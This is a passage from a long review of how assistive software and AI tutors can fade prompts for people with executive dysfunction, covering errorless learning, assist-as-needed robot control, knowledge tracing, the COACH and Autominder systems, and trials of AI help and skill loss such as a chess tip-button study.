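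In a further analysis published in 2016, Bertens, Kessels and colleagues found that the two groups improved about equally on tests of executive function and in quality of life. In *Moderators, mediators, and nonspecific predictors of treatment outcome* (2016), patients with a higher estimated IQ did better after the errorless version, and older patients did better after the usual one, so errorless teaching doesn't clearly suit the weakest patients best.

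### Does the fading itself help?

None of these trials compared faded prompts with the same prompts left in place. The closest evidence comes from software that supports students through open-ended problems in science and mathematics. *A Pilot Meta-Analysis of Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2015) found that whether and how the support faded explained 30 per cent of the variation in results. It found larger benefits when the support never faded than when it faded on a fixed timetable.

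Belland, Walker and colleagues pooled 97 results from 35 studies in *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics*. Support that shrank or grew according to the student's performance had a larger effect than support that faded on a fixed timetable. A larger 2017 analysis, *Synthesizing results from empirical research*, covered 333 results from 144 studies. The average benefit was 0.46 standard deviations, and the effect was consistently positive across different types of support.

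Software can therefore help students learn even if its help never fades, and removing help on a fixed schedule may be worse than keeping it. With a fixed schedule, some people lose help before they are ready, and others keep getting it after they no longer need it. However, these analyses compared results across studies that also differed in their students and subjects. A proper test would randomly assign people to faded or constant help and then measure what each group could do alone. Recent work on AI hasn't filled this gap. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, for example, compared kinds of coaching for people writing in a second language but did not vary how fast the coaching faded.

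The case for fading is thus mainly practical. If the aim is for someone to act without prompts, the prompts have to stop at some point. Reducing them according to the person's performance shows whether each reduction was too large.

### A prompt ladder for the weekly shop

This example is invented and is not a tested treatment. A man with a brain injury lives alone and plans his food shop every Friday with an assistant. The plan has six steps: choose the dinners, check the cupboards, list what is missing, add household items, compare the list with his budget, and pick a time to go. The assistant can help at five prompt levels.

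| Prompt level | What the assistant does | What the man has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gives the answer at each step: "Have pasta on Monday" | Write it down |
| 4 | Names each step: "Now check your cupboards" | Carry out the step |
| 3 | Asks a question before each step: "What do you need to do next?" | Work out the step and carry it out |
| 2 | Names the goal once: "Plan this week's shop" | Remember, order and carry out all six steps |
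| 1 | Sends one alert with no message | Recall the goal as well |

A step counts as right if he needs no more help than the current level provides. If he gets stuck or makes a mistake, the assistant gives him the answer, so that he still has food for the week, and counts the step as missed. The rules for changing levels are adapted from Sean O'Neill and colleagues. If he gets five or six steps right, the next session is one level lower. If he misses two steps in a row, or three in total, the next session is one level higher. Otherwise the level stays the same.

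| Session | Prompt level | Steps right | Next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | Level 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | Level 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 (misses not in a row) | Level 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | Level 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | Level 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | Level 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 (two misses in a row) | Level 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | Level 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | Level 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | No prompt |

The relapse in sessions 6 and 7 happens because his vegetarian sister comes to stay for two weeks. He chooses his usual dinners, buys too little and forgets that the budget has to cover two people. The assistant temporarily gives more help. After she leaves, he returns to the earlier, lower level of help in three sessions.

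With only six steps a week, luck affects the results. If a man has an even chance of getting each step right, he will get five or more right in 7 of every 64 sessions, or about one in nine, and the assistant will reduce its help too early. If he gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, he will fall short of five in about one session in nine, and the assistant will keep helping for longer than necessary. Both figures assume that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others. Requiring two good sessions in a row would reduce the chance of a lucky pass to about 1 in 84, but getting through the five levels would then take at least ten weeks.

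### Planning has no fixed answer

The sister's visit also shows a limit of the comparison with flags and laundry. A flag always has the same name, so a pupil who gets it wrong has forgotten it or never learned it. The man's usual list was right in session 5 but wrong in session 6 because his situation had changed. Nobody could tell from his scores alone whether he had lost a skill or met a problem he had never known how to solve. His recovery in session 8 is just as hard to interpret, since he was planning for one person again by then.

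Most of the fading studies had only three or four participants, many of them children with developmental disabilities, and taught fixed responses. The children also earned snacks and tokens, while the adult's main reward is having food in the house. The results for adults with brain injuries are more relevant, but the advantage was still clearest for what people had practised. Powell's participants did no better on an unfamiliar program, and Glisky's had trouble when the wording changed.

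Preventing errors could even make it harder for people to handle something new. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* pooled 24 studies, covering 2,183 people, of training that encourages learners to make mistakes and learn from them. This training worked better than the alternatives by 0.44 standard deviations, and by 0.56 on transfer after the training. But it requires learners to notice a mistake and remember it next time, which many people with executive dysfunction find difficult. Powell and colleagues note that faster fading, which makes people work harder to recall, may suit those with milder memory problems.

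An assistant could treat the fixed and the changing parts of planning differently. The six steps of the shop are the same every week, so it makes sense to teach them with as few errors as possible and then fade the prompts. What goes on the list changes, and forgetting the rice does little harm, so the assistant could let the man make a mistake with the list, point it out while he can still see the empty shelf, and ask what he would check next time. No trial has tested this combination in people with executive dysfunction. To find out whether it teaches planning, researchers would have to deliberately include weeks like the one when the sister visits.

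## How can software decide how much help to give?

Software can set the amount of help from a person's recent errors, from an estimate of their skill, or by weighing the drawbacks of a prompt against the harm of a missed step. Engineers have built all three kinds of rule, for therapy robots, tutoring programs and reminder systems. All three depend on detecting whether an attempt succeeded, which is often impossible when the task is to plan a week. An assistant for people with executive dysfunction therefore also needs rules for when success is unclear.

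| Rule | What the software needs | What it calculates | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist-as-needed control | The size of the latest error | The next amount of help | How much to help on the next attempt |
| Knowledge tracing | Whether each attempt succeeded, and with how much help | The probability that the person has the skill | Whether to reduce the help |
| Cost-based prompting | Signs of what the person is doing, and a value for each outcome | The expected gains and costs of each option | Whether to wait, prompt or call somebody |

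### Help that shrinks when errors stop

Physiotherapists try to give a patient only as much help with a movement as the patient needs. Engineers who build robots for movement therapy call this principle assist-as-needed, and have turned it into a formula:

next help = f × current help + g × error

The forgetting factor, f, is the share of the current help that carries over to the next attempt. The gain, g, sets how strongly the help responds to an error. If f is below 1, help shrinks whenever the person stops making errors.

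Suppose an assistant uses this rule with the man who plans his food shop every Friday. It rates its help from 0 to 5 and starts at 5, with f = 0.8 and g = 0.5. The error is the number of steps he misses.

| Weeks since the start | Help if he misses no steps | Help if he misses one step every week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

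If he misses one step every week, help settles at the level where the error adds back as much as the forgetting factor removes. That level is g × error / (1 − f), or 0.5 × 1 / 0.2 = 2.5. If he missed two steps every week, help would stay at 5. With f = 1, help would not fall after a perfect week, so he could shop for years without a mistake and still be given all the answers.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule of this kind by finding the force that minimises a weighted sum of squared walking errors and squared robot force. They tested it on ten healthy people on a treadmill. To imitate an injury, a robot pushed one leg upwards on each forward swing, making people step too high. The robot then cancelled part of its own push, using the rule to recalculate the amount after every step. Occasionally, the researchers switched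 off both the push and the assistance without warning. People who had learned to counteract the push briefly overcorrected, which showed how much they had learned.

At first the help shrank but never reached zero, because the rule treated normal variation in how high people lifted their feet as an error. The researchers then changed the rule to ignore variation within each person's normal range. The help faded to zero for all ten people, and they overcorrected about as much as they had after practising without help. An assistant for planning would need a similar allowance, because people with no impairment also forget things.

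The value of f also matters, because people reduce their own effort when they make no errors. In earlier measurements, walkers who made no error carried over an average of 76 per cent of their extra muscle force from one step to the next. If the robot's help shrinks more slowly than that, the robot ends up doing the work. Emken and colleagues' formula gives the robot an f of about 0.40. When they set it to 0.90 for four of the participants, the robot ended up cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 per cent of the push. These participants overcorrected significantly less afterwards, so they had learned less.

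Researchers call this tendency to let the robot do the work "slacking". *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when errors are small, so the term doesn't imply laziness. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) describes patients with partial spinal cord injuries who used 60 per cent less energy when a stiffly controlled robot helped them walk than when therapists did. In another study, stroke patients let a robot do most of the lifting when they raised their arm. After the engineers added a forgetting factor, the patients worked harder and their movements became only slightly less accurate.

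Slacking probably slows recovery, though most of the evidence is indirect. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more improved less, but worse injuries could explain both. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* names only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the comparison treatment. One tested an early version of the Lokomat, a robot that helps patients walk, which did nothing to prevent slacking. Engineers are still designing controllers to reduce slacking, as in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*.

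Whether help fades depends on whose effort the designer tries to minimise. The treadmill rule reduces help over time because it penalises the robot's force. *Computational neurorehabilitation* describes the opposite case, in which a trainer minimises errors and the patient's effort, and so moves the limb while the patient stays passive. An assistant designed to get errands done with as little user effort as possible would have the same flaw.

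The treadmill numbers can't be used in software that helps with planning. The walkers adapted within tens of steps, while rehabilitation takes months, and Emken and colleagues stress that their experiment was not rehabilitation. They also point out that people learn more slowly with this kind of help than without it. Such help therefore suits tasks where large errors are dangerous or discouraging better than tasks where errors are harmless.

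### Estimating skill from successes

Assist-as-needed control responds to errors but keeps no estimate of what the person can do alone. Tutoring programs often do this with Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced. The method assumes that a person either has a skill or doesn't, and calculates the probability that they have it. The slip rate is the chance that someone who has the skill fails anyway. The guess rate is the chance that someone without it succeeds. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give the formula for updating the estimate after a success:

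new estimate = old estimate × (1 − slip) / [old estimate × (1 − slip) + (1 − old estimate) × guess]

Suppose the assistant estimates a 0.5 chance that the man can work out the next step of his shopping trip, with a slip rate of 0.1 (the chance that he gets the step wrong even though he can work it out). Without a prompt, he might guess the right step one time in five, a guess rate of 0.2. An unprompted success then raises the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

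If the assistant has just told him to check his cupboards, he will probably check them even if he could not have thought of it himself. With a guess rate of 0.8, the same success raises the estimate only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. He would need thirteen heavily prompted successes in a row to provide as much evidence as one unprompted success, so success under strong prompts is a weak reason to reduce help.

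The estimate should also account for prompts when a person fails. With these rates, a failure without a prompt lowers the estimate to 0.11, but a failure after a strong prompt lowers it only to 0.33. Failing with more help should lower the estimate more. The error comes from using the same slip rate for both cases, because a person who has the skill and gets a strong prompt should hardly ever fail. With a slip rate of 0.02 for strong prompts, the estimate falls to 0.09. Designers should therefore set both rates separately for each prompt level, much as a version of the method listed by Pradhan and colleagues does for each question.

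After each attempt, the program also raises the estimate to allow for what the person may have learned from it. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of teaching the skill, twelve heavily prompted successes raise the estimate from 0.5 to just over 0.95. The successes alone would raise it only to 0.80. The rest of the increase comes from assuming that prompted practice teaches the skill. If the man has only been following instructions, the assistant will withdraw its help too early.

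More data of the same kind may not correct the mistake, because different combinations of rates can fit the same record equally well. A long run of prompted successes could mean that the man has learned the skill or that the prompts made success easy. Designers often limit the rates to rule out absurd answers. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching notes, Corbett and Anderson originally kept the guess rate below 0.3. The notes also cite education researcher Ryan Baker's view that behaviour no longer means what it seems to when either rate is above 0.5. But a guess rate of 0.8, which would be a bad sign for an ordinary test question, is realistic for a strong prompt. The best remedy is an occasional attempt with little or no help, on a task where failure does no harm.

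A prompt can help with the current attempt, teach something for later, or both. In *Does help help?*, Beck, Chang and colleagues (2008) separated these two effects in a reading tutor and found that its help had both. But when they analysed the help in two other ways, including as an experimental trial, it appeared to do harm. They argue that their model is the most reliable of the three methods, but estimates of what an assistant's prompts teach could depend just as heavily on the method used.

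The software may also fail to detect help from elsewhere. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared students' answers to mathematics problems before and after the release of ChatGPT. On word problems, which a chatbot can easily solve, students appeared to do better after the release when unsupervised, but did worse in supervised tests. Other changes over those years may have contributed, but a program that counted the unsupervised answers as unaided would have overestimated these students. An assistant could likewise overestimate a man's planning ability if his wife reminds him to check the cupboards.

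### Putting a price on each prompt

Knowledge tracing estimates a skill but doesn't determine whether to prompt. Software can make that choice using decision theory, which compares options by the value of each possible result, weighted by how likely it is. COACH, a system developed in Toronto to help people with dementia wash their hands, chooses prompts this way. A camera above the sink tracks the person's hands and the towel. From their positions, the software estimates how far along the person is, whether they are aware of what they are doing, how well they respond to prompts, and how severe their dementia is. It can then wait, give a short or a detailed spoken prompt, add a video, or call a caregiver.

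*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes how the software scores these options. Finishing the task earns a large reward. Each prompt carries a penalty, which is larger for more detailed prompts because they may make people feel less independent. The penalty also increases if the person seems aware of what they are doing, or if the software gives two prompts in a row. Calling the caregiver carries a large penalty if the person is aware or responsive. The software chooses the action with the highest expected total of rewards minus penalties over the rest of the task.

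*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) tested COACH with six residents of a care home. The residents washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks, with COACH off and on in alternating two-week periods. The five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.4 of the 5 steps without a caregiver's help when COACH was off, and 4.9 when it was on. Caregivers had to step in 1.7 times per wash without COACH and 0.6 times with it.

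These gains don't show that people needed less prompting, because the researchers counted a step as independent even if COACH had prompted it. Performance fell when they switched COACH off again, so Mihailidis and colleagues attribute the gains to the device rather than to learning. One woman managed 3.6 steps at first, 5.0 with COACH, 4.5 after they switched it off and 5.0 when they switched it back on. She may have stayed above 3.6 because she had learned a little or become used to the washroom.

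Even with a camera and only five steps, COACH often misjudged what was happening. It failed to respond to 11 per cent of people's errors and prompted them in 26 per cent of the cases where they were acting correctly. About half of its 299 prompts were unnecessary. Most of these told people to use the soap, often after they had finished washing. The designers had made the software gradually lower its estimate of how likely it was that the task was complete, so that it could correct its own mistakes, and the estimate had time to fall when people dried their hands slowly. The unnecessary prompts irritated or confused some people, and one person often told the device to "shut up". Anyone who followed an unnecessary prompt had to repeat steps and usually needed the caregiver's help.

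COACH may also have helped by waiting. People sometimes paused for several seconds, during which most caregivers would probably have stepped in, and then carried on correctly. However, one woman ignored COACH's prompts to use the soap but used it when a caregiver asked her to.

Reminders for a whole day involve a similar trade-off. The Autominder system tracks a person's daily plan and reminds them of activities they have not yet done. Rudary, Singh and Pollack (2004), in *Adaptive Cognitive Orthotics*, warned that reminding people of everything as early as possible could make them rely on the system too much. They built a version that uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns which earn the most points. The software gains 1 point when the person starts or finishes an activity on time, loses 1 point when they break a time limit, and loses 0.6 points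 for each reminder it gives.

If a person forgets an activity one day in four, the software scores highest by waiting to remind them. It earns 2 points when the person does the activity on time and loses 0.6 for each reminder. Reminding them early every day guarantees the 2 points, for a score of 1.4. Never reminding them averages 1.5. Reminding them at the last minute, and only if they haven't yet acted, averages 2 − (0.25 × 0.6), or 1.85.

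The software learned this policy from about ten days of data. It reminded the person early about activities they always forgot, and kept a last-minute reminder as a safety net for the others. It also learned to give no reminders after a good night's sleep and to remind the person of everything after a bad one. With a realistic plan of medicines, meals and chores, it took about thirty days to perform well.

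However, these tests used only simulated users, with simulated good and bad nights. Rudary and colleagues set each user's forgetfulness in advance, and reminders could not change it. A simulated user could therefore neither learn from reminders nor become dependent on them.

Neither system accounts for what the person will be able to do alone next month. The penalty for each prompt limits help on the day, which may leave room for practice, but it doesn't reflect whether a prompt teaches or replaces thinking. That may not matter for someone with advancing dementia. For someone who could regain part of a skill, the software would need to estimate how each prompt affects later unaided performance, and nobody had measured that for either system.

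### When the task is to plan a week

Assist-as-needed control usually requires engineers to specify the right movement in advance, but an open-ended plan has no single right sequence of steps to specify. The woman who needs a blood pressure check might ask her brother for a lift before looking at her work rota because he is free only on Tuesdays. An assistant that treated this order as an error and corrected her would be wrong, and might teach her to wait for instructions. Her plan could also look sensible but fail because the surgery takes three days to issue a prescription, and the assistant would find out days later, if at all.

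Often the software's only evidence would be what the user tells it, and people with poor insight may report success when they have missed something. It could look for firmer evidence, such as a booking confirmation or a paid bill. These show that a step happened, but not who thought of it.

Ability also changes from day to day with tiredness and mood. A program that keeps only one estimate of ability can't distinguish a single bad day from a lost skill. COACH carries over its estimate of how severe a person's dementia is from one wash to the next, but resets its estimates of responsiveness and awareness each time. An assistant could likewise separate what a person can usually do from what they can manage today. After a bad night, it would give more help that day without treating the skill as lost.

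Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Forgetting the rice is a nuisance, but missing a shift could cost the man his job, and missing a dose could put him in hospital. A record of successes can't easily show that it is safe to withdraw help from the riskier tasks. Fourteen successes in a row without help give 95 per cent confidence that he misses no more than one time in five, which is acceptable for remembering the rice. Showing with the same confidence that he misses no more than one time in a hundred would take 299 successes in a row, which means ten months for a daily tablet and nearly six years for a weekly task. His ability could change in that time.

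### What to do when the software is unsure

The fall-back rules below are a proposal that borrows from the systems above. No trial has tested them together.

| Situation | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| A missed step could do serious harm | Gives the person time to act, then reminds them while there is still time. It never withdraws this reminder automatically. |
| It can't tell whether the person did a step | Keeps the help at the same level and doesn't count the step as a success. |
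| The person misses several steps close together | Raises the help at once, by more than one level if necessary, then lowers it one level at a time. |
| The person has slept badly or feels low | Gives more help for that day only. |
| The person doesn't respond to two prompts about something urgent | Contacts someone the person has chosen. |
| The assistant stops working | Leaves the essential reminders to ordinary phone alarms set in advance. |

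The rule for several misses resembles one that Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe for an ankle brace. If the wearer's foot didn't slap the ground in the last five steps, the brace reduced its support by a fixed amount. If the foot slapped more than twice, the brace increased its support in proportion to the number of slaps.

Raising help quickly and lowering it slowly protects people from missed steps, but it also encourages slacking. The treadmill experiment prevented slacking by reducing help quickly. The assistant could follow different rules for different tasks. It can reduce help with the shopping list quickly, but it should reduce help with tablets slowly and always keep the last-minute reminder.

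The software also has to learn differently for different tasks. While adapting to long-term changes, Rudary and colleagues' program chose an action at random one time in ten to find out whether something else worked better. That is reasonable with simulated people or a shopping list, but with medicine it could mean withholding a reminder that somebody needs. For medicine, the assistant should experiment only with the timing or wording of prompts that come before the safety net.

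The person could start waiting for the last-minute reminder, which is meant only as a safety net. To check for this, the assistant can record whether he takes his tablets before the reminder or only after it. If he waits for it nearly every day, he isn't yet managing alone, even if he never misses a dose.

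## Which assistant designs keep the person doing the planning?

People seem to do more of the thinking when an assistant points out that a decision matters, waits for their attempt, and only then shows a good answer. The main evidence is a twelve-week chess trial in which players who could also see the answer before they moved improved less than half as much. Telling people how they have been using an assistant may help too. But researchers tested these designs on people without known planning problems, and some work only if users notice and change their own habits.

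In 2007, the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the underlying problem of how much help to give the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, an entry in a research wiki, describes the tradeoff. People who get little help have to work things out for themselves, but they may flounder, become frustrated and waste time. More help gives them information they would not have come up with, but they may lose interest or fail to remember it. Koedinger and Aleven did not expect either more or less help to be better in general. They wanted researchers to split help into separate dimensions and find the best setting of each for a particular goal and learner.

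A prompt ladder changes how much help users get. Designers can also change who decides when help comes, what feedback users get on their own use of it, and what users have to do before they receive it.

### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani trained 216 chess club members on a platform they had built. Glessmer (2026) reports in a teaching blog post, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, that all the players had at least a year of training and about half were 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

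The players practised against a chess program set to their level. At critical points, the platform alerted them that there was a best move to find, without showing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed it and explained why it mattered. The researchers also gave one randomly chosen group a button that players could press before they moved to see the best move, the idea behind it and a way to continue. *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's page, confirms that the button was the only difference between the groups.

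*How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis's account of the trial in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that players without the button improved by 64 per cent over the twelve weeks. Those with it improved by 30 per cent, although they had done better in their practice games at first. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained when the researchers retested the players some weeks after the training.

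The players without the button were still shown the best move whenever they missed it at a critical point, but only after they had tried to find it. An assistant may therefore not have to hide a good plan from its user, as long as the user tries to plan first.

Players with the button also played 24 per cent fewer practice games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. Less practice probably explains part of the gap, but not all. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24 per cent fewer would have reduced the gain from 64 per cent to about 49 per cent, not 30 per cent. Most of the harm came from asking for help with positions that a player could have solved with some effort, while help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This finding is less certain because the players chose when to press the button.

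Players with the tip button knew they were relying on it too much. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said. Yet requests rose from about five per game in the first week to eleven in the last. When asked how they would like to train in future, 40 per cent of these players chose to have no tips at all, the most popular answer. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less from having the button, but strong players did not lose less than beginners.

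The trial can't show how much the alerts contributed, because both groups received them. Club members who did not join the trial improved less than either group, but keener players may have been more likely to sign up. A chess program can calculate the best move and identify when it matters, while an assistant that helps plan a week usually can't. It could still identify some critical moments from a calendar or a prescription date. An alert at one of those moments would be more like the chess alerts than the "STOP" texts were, because the texts arrived at random.

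Software that delays help doesn't always do better. In an experiment reported in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 students had 25 minutes with an economics textbook, and one group could not use an AI tutor for the first ten. That group learned less than students with free access, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.066). Students with free access read for nearly six minutes before asking the tutor anything, while those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could.

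The tutor could explain the textbook, but the students hadn't seen the test questions, so they had no answers to copy. The chess button gave players the answer they were supposed to find. The fixed wait also didn't account for whether a student was stuck. In her interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani suggests making people wait, perhaps for thirty seconds, or limiting how often they can ask. For planning, an assistant would probably do better to wait for an attempt than for a set time, because people who can't get started could spend the thirty seconds doing nothing.

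### Telling people who did the work

The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school trial restricted the help pupils could get. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left full answers available and tried to change what people asked for.

In the study, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems online and then answered six test questions alone. One group had no AI, and the others had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if someone explicitly asked for it.

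After each problem, some participants received feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, with a suggestion of something to notice next time. A chart showed where their work fell on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback never included instructions on how much help to ask for.

Others earned ten points for a correct answer if they worked alone or asked only for general guidance, five if they asked for an intermediate result, and one if they asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

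| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct answers in the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report the effects of feedback as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With feedback, the odds of asking for the full answer roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00), and the odds of answering a test question correctly rose by about half (odds ratio 1.51, confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The evidence is weak because the researchers used one-sided tests and both confidence intervals reach 1.

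The points had no significant effect on either outcome. They led people to use the assistant less overall, but most requests were still for full answers. People who earned points also found the work more effortful than those who received feedback.

Even if the feedback had a real effect, it only brought people to about the level of those who had never had AI. It isn't clear that there was much harm to prevent, because people who had the assistant without feedback or points did not do significantly worse than the group without AI. Maier and colleagues think this may be because people had to ask for a full answer. Fewer than 40 per cent of that group ever asked for one, whereas most people surveyed in Grace Liu's fraction study had used the assistant mainly for answers. Giving the full answer only on request may be a simple safeguard, though this experiment did not include an assistant that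 volunteered full answers for comparison.

The feedback seems to have interrupted a habit of asking for full answers. People who received it were about as likely as others to ask for at least one full answer. But after asking for one, they asked for another on the next problem 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for people without feedback. Those who received feedback did not get better at predicting their test scores, so there is little sign that they understood their abilities better.

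Making help more expensive also had unclear results in another study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), in which 75 people practised logic puzzles with cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none. People asked for more help when it was cheap. Afterwards, the number of objects they placed correctly per minute had risen by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. We would expect this order if easy help reduces learning, but even the largest difference was only weakly significant.

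Users' opinions of these designs are a poor substitute for testing. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that guides people towards more specific requests for help. People who used the tool thought it helped them manage their own learning, but their scores on a questionnaire about this changed no more than those of people who used an ordinary version.

### Questions about a finished plan

An assistant can also write the whole plan and make the user examine it before continuing. Designers call such a required step a cognitive forcing function. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people in Britain and the United States, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

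One group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance, meaning accepting a flawed plan, was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who imagined a step failing. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions appeared less accurate than the people who only clicked. The experiment therefore provides weak support for any of the questions. Participants found it more helpful to imagine a step failing, although the people who did so accepted flawed plans most often.

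Ghosh and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became better at planning, since no participant wrote a plan alone before or after the exercise. People might learn to find the weak step in an assistant's plan and still be unable to write one themselves. Checking a plan is useful in its own right, especially when an app may give dangerous instructions, such as taking a microwave apart. But executive dysfunction also impairs this ability, so some users would need help to find the weak step.

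### What it costs to hold back

Questions take longer to act on than answers, and may lead to worse work. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) asked twenty graduate students to write mathematics problems and revise them with help from GPT-4o. The model sometimes gave them two guiding questions and sometimes two rewritten versions of their problem. The students spent longer revising when they got questions, and their problems improved less. Sharmin and colleagues did not test whether the students learned more from one kind of help than the other. A similar delay and slight loss of quality might do harm when someone is planning how to renew a prescription, though they do none in a mathematics exercise.

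People can also get discouraged. Myung and colleagues, who studied the Korean writing lessons, read fifteen pupils' conversations closely and counted signs of annoyance, confusion and indifference. They found about eleven per session among the weakest pupils and four among the strongest. The weaker pupils often answered one hint after another with "I don't know".

Of the sentences the weakest group built with the tool, 86 per cent were grammatically correct. When they wrote the same essay alone two or three weeks later, they correctly reproduced only 14 per cent of those sentences, compared with 66 per cent for the strongest group. This comparison exaggerates how differently the tool worked for the two groups, because Myung and colleagues had sorted the pupils by their marks on that same unaided essay, which made the weakest group almost certain to do worse.

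Users can also bypass the limits. Maier and colleagues cite research suggesting that students do so when unrestricted help is available, and an adult with a phone can open another chatbot in seconds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have learning modes that favour guiding questions, but users have to choose them, and someone who badly wants an answer may not.

### One request, four replies

Suppose the woman with the blood pressure tablets tells her assistant that they will run out in ten days and asks what to do. The assistant could reply in four ways.

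| Type of reply | What the assistant writes | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan | "Check your rota tonight. Then book a blood pressure check on the surgery's website, and ask your brother for a lift." | Carry out the steps |
| Partial plan | "You need a blood pressure check before they'll renew the prescription. Start with your rota. What comes next?" | Work out the remaining steps, then carry them all out |
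| Question | "What does the surgery need from you before it will renew them?" | Remember the check, think of ways to arrange it, order the steps and carry them out |
| Bare alert | "Stop and make a plan." | Everything except realizing that she needs a plan |

The bare alert is not much use here, because she has already asked about the problem. It would help more a few days earlier, if the packet was running low and she hadn't mentioned it. The question suits someone who knows about the check but doesn't think of it at the right moment, and it resembles the guided questioning therapists use. The partial plan suits someone who loses track of the order of the steps. If she has only one day of tablets left, or is too tired to think, the assistant should give her the full plan.

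To follow the chess design, the assistant would ask its question and wait for her plan. If she plans to book before checking her rota, it could reply, "You might be working that morning. Check your rota before you confirm." She would see a better plan only after making her own, and she would learn why the order matters.

After the errand, the assistant would give her the kind of feedback Maier tested. It might say, "You noticed the tablets were running out and chose the website. I put the steps in order." It could repeat this just before her next errand, when she can act on it.

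With a forcing function, the assistant would give her the full plan straight away but ask her a question before she could save it, such as "What does this plan assume about Thursday morning?" The plan assumes she isn't at work then. If she can't find the answer, the assistant should tell her, because otherwise she couldn't save a plan she needs.

She would also need a way to tell the assistant that she is stuck. A button marked "Just tell me" might tempt her more and more, as the chess button tempted the players. Without one, she might give up or turn to another chatbot. A possible compromise, which no trial has tested, is to give her the full plan once she has suggested one step, however poor, or immediately if the errand is urgent.

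### People who can't easily monitor themselves

Feedback on AI use changes the woman's behaviour only if she reads it, accepts that it is true, remembers it when she next wants help, and then asks for less. She may not believe that the assistant did most of the planning if she has poor insight, and she may forget the message before her next errand if her memory is poor. Maier's participants saw their feedback just before the next fraction problem, but the woman might not plan anything else for a week.

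Even if she remembers the warning, goal neglect may keep her from acting on it. The chess players had no known impairment, yet they kept pressing the button after recognising that it harmed their learning. A warning alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for someone whose main difficulty is turning intentions into actions.

AI may also weaken self-monitoring in people with no impairment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less and gained no more knowledge than the others. In the economics experiment, Fischer and colleagues found clear benefits from the AI tutor only among students who said they rarely put off important study, and among those who did not much mind being bored. They call these patterns only suggestive because the groups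 were small.

People who are bad at keeping track of who did what might instead gain the most from feedback, because the software takes over that part of the monitoring. Maier and colleagues found no sign that feedback worked less well for people who had little confidence in their ability or disliked hard thinking. But they did not test for impaired self-monitoring, which is different from both traits.

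The chess design requires less of users because the software sends the alert and shows the answer only after an attempt, so they don't have to ration their own help. Some users might also choose such limits in advance, as the players who wanted no tips presumably would have. They would then need self-control only when choosing the setting, rather than every time they were tempted. But someone with poor insight might see no reason to choose it.

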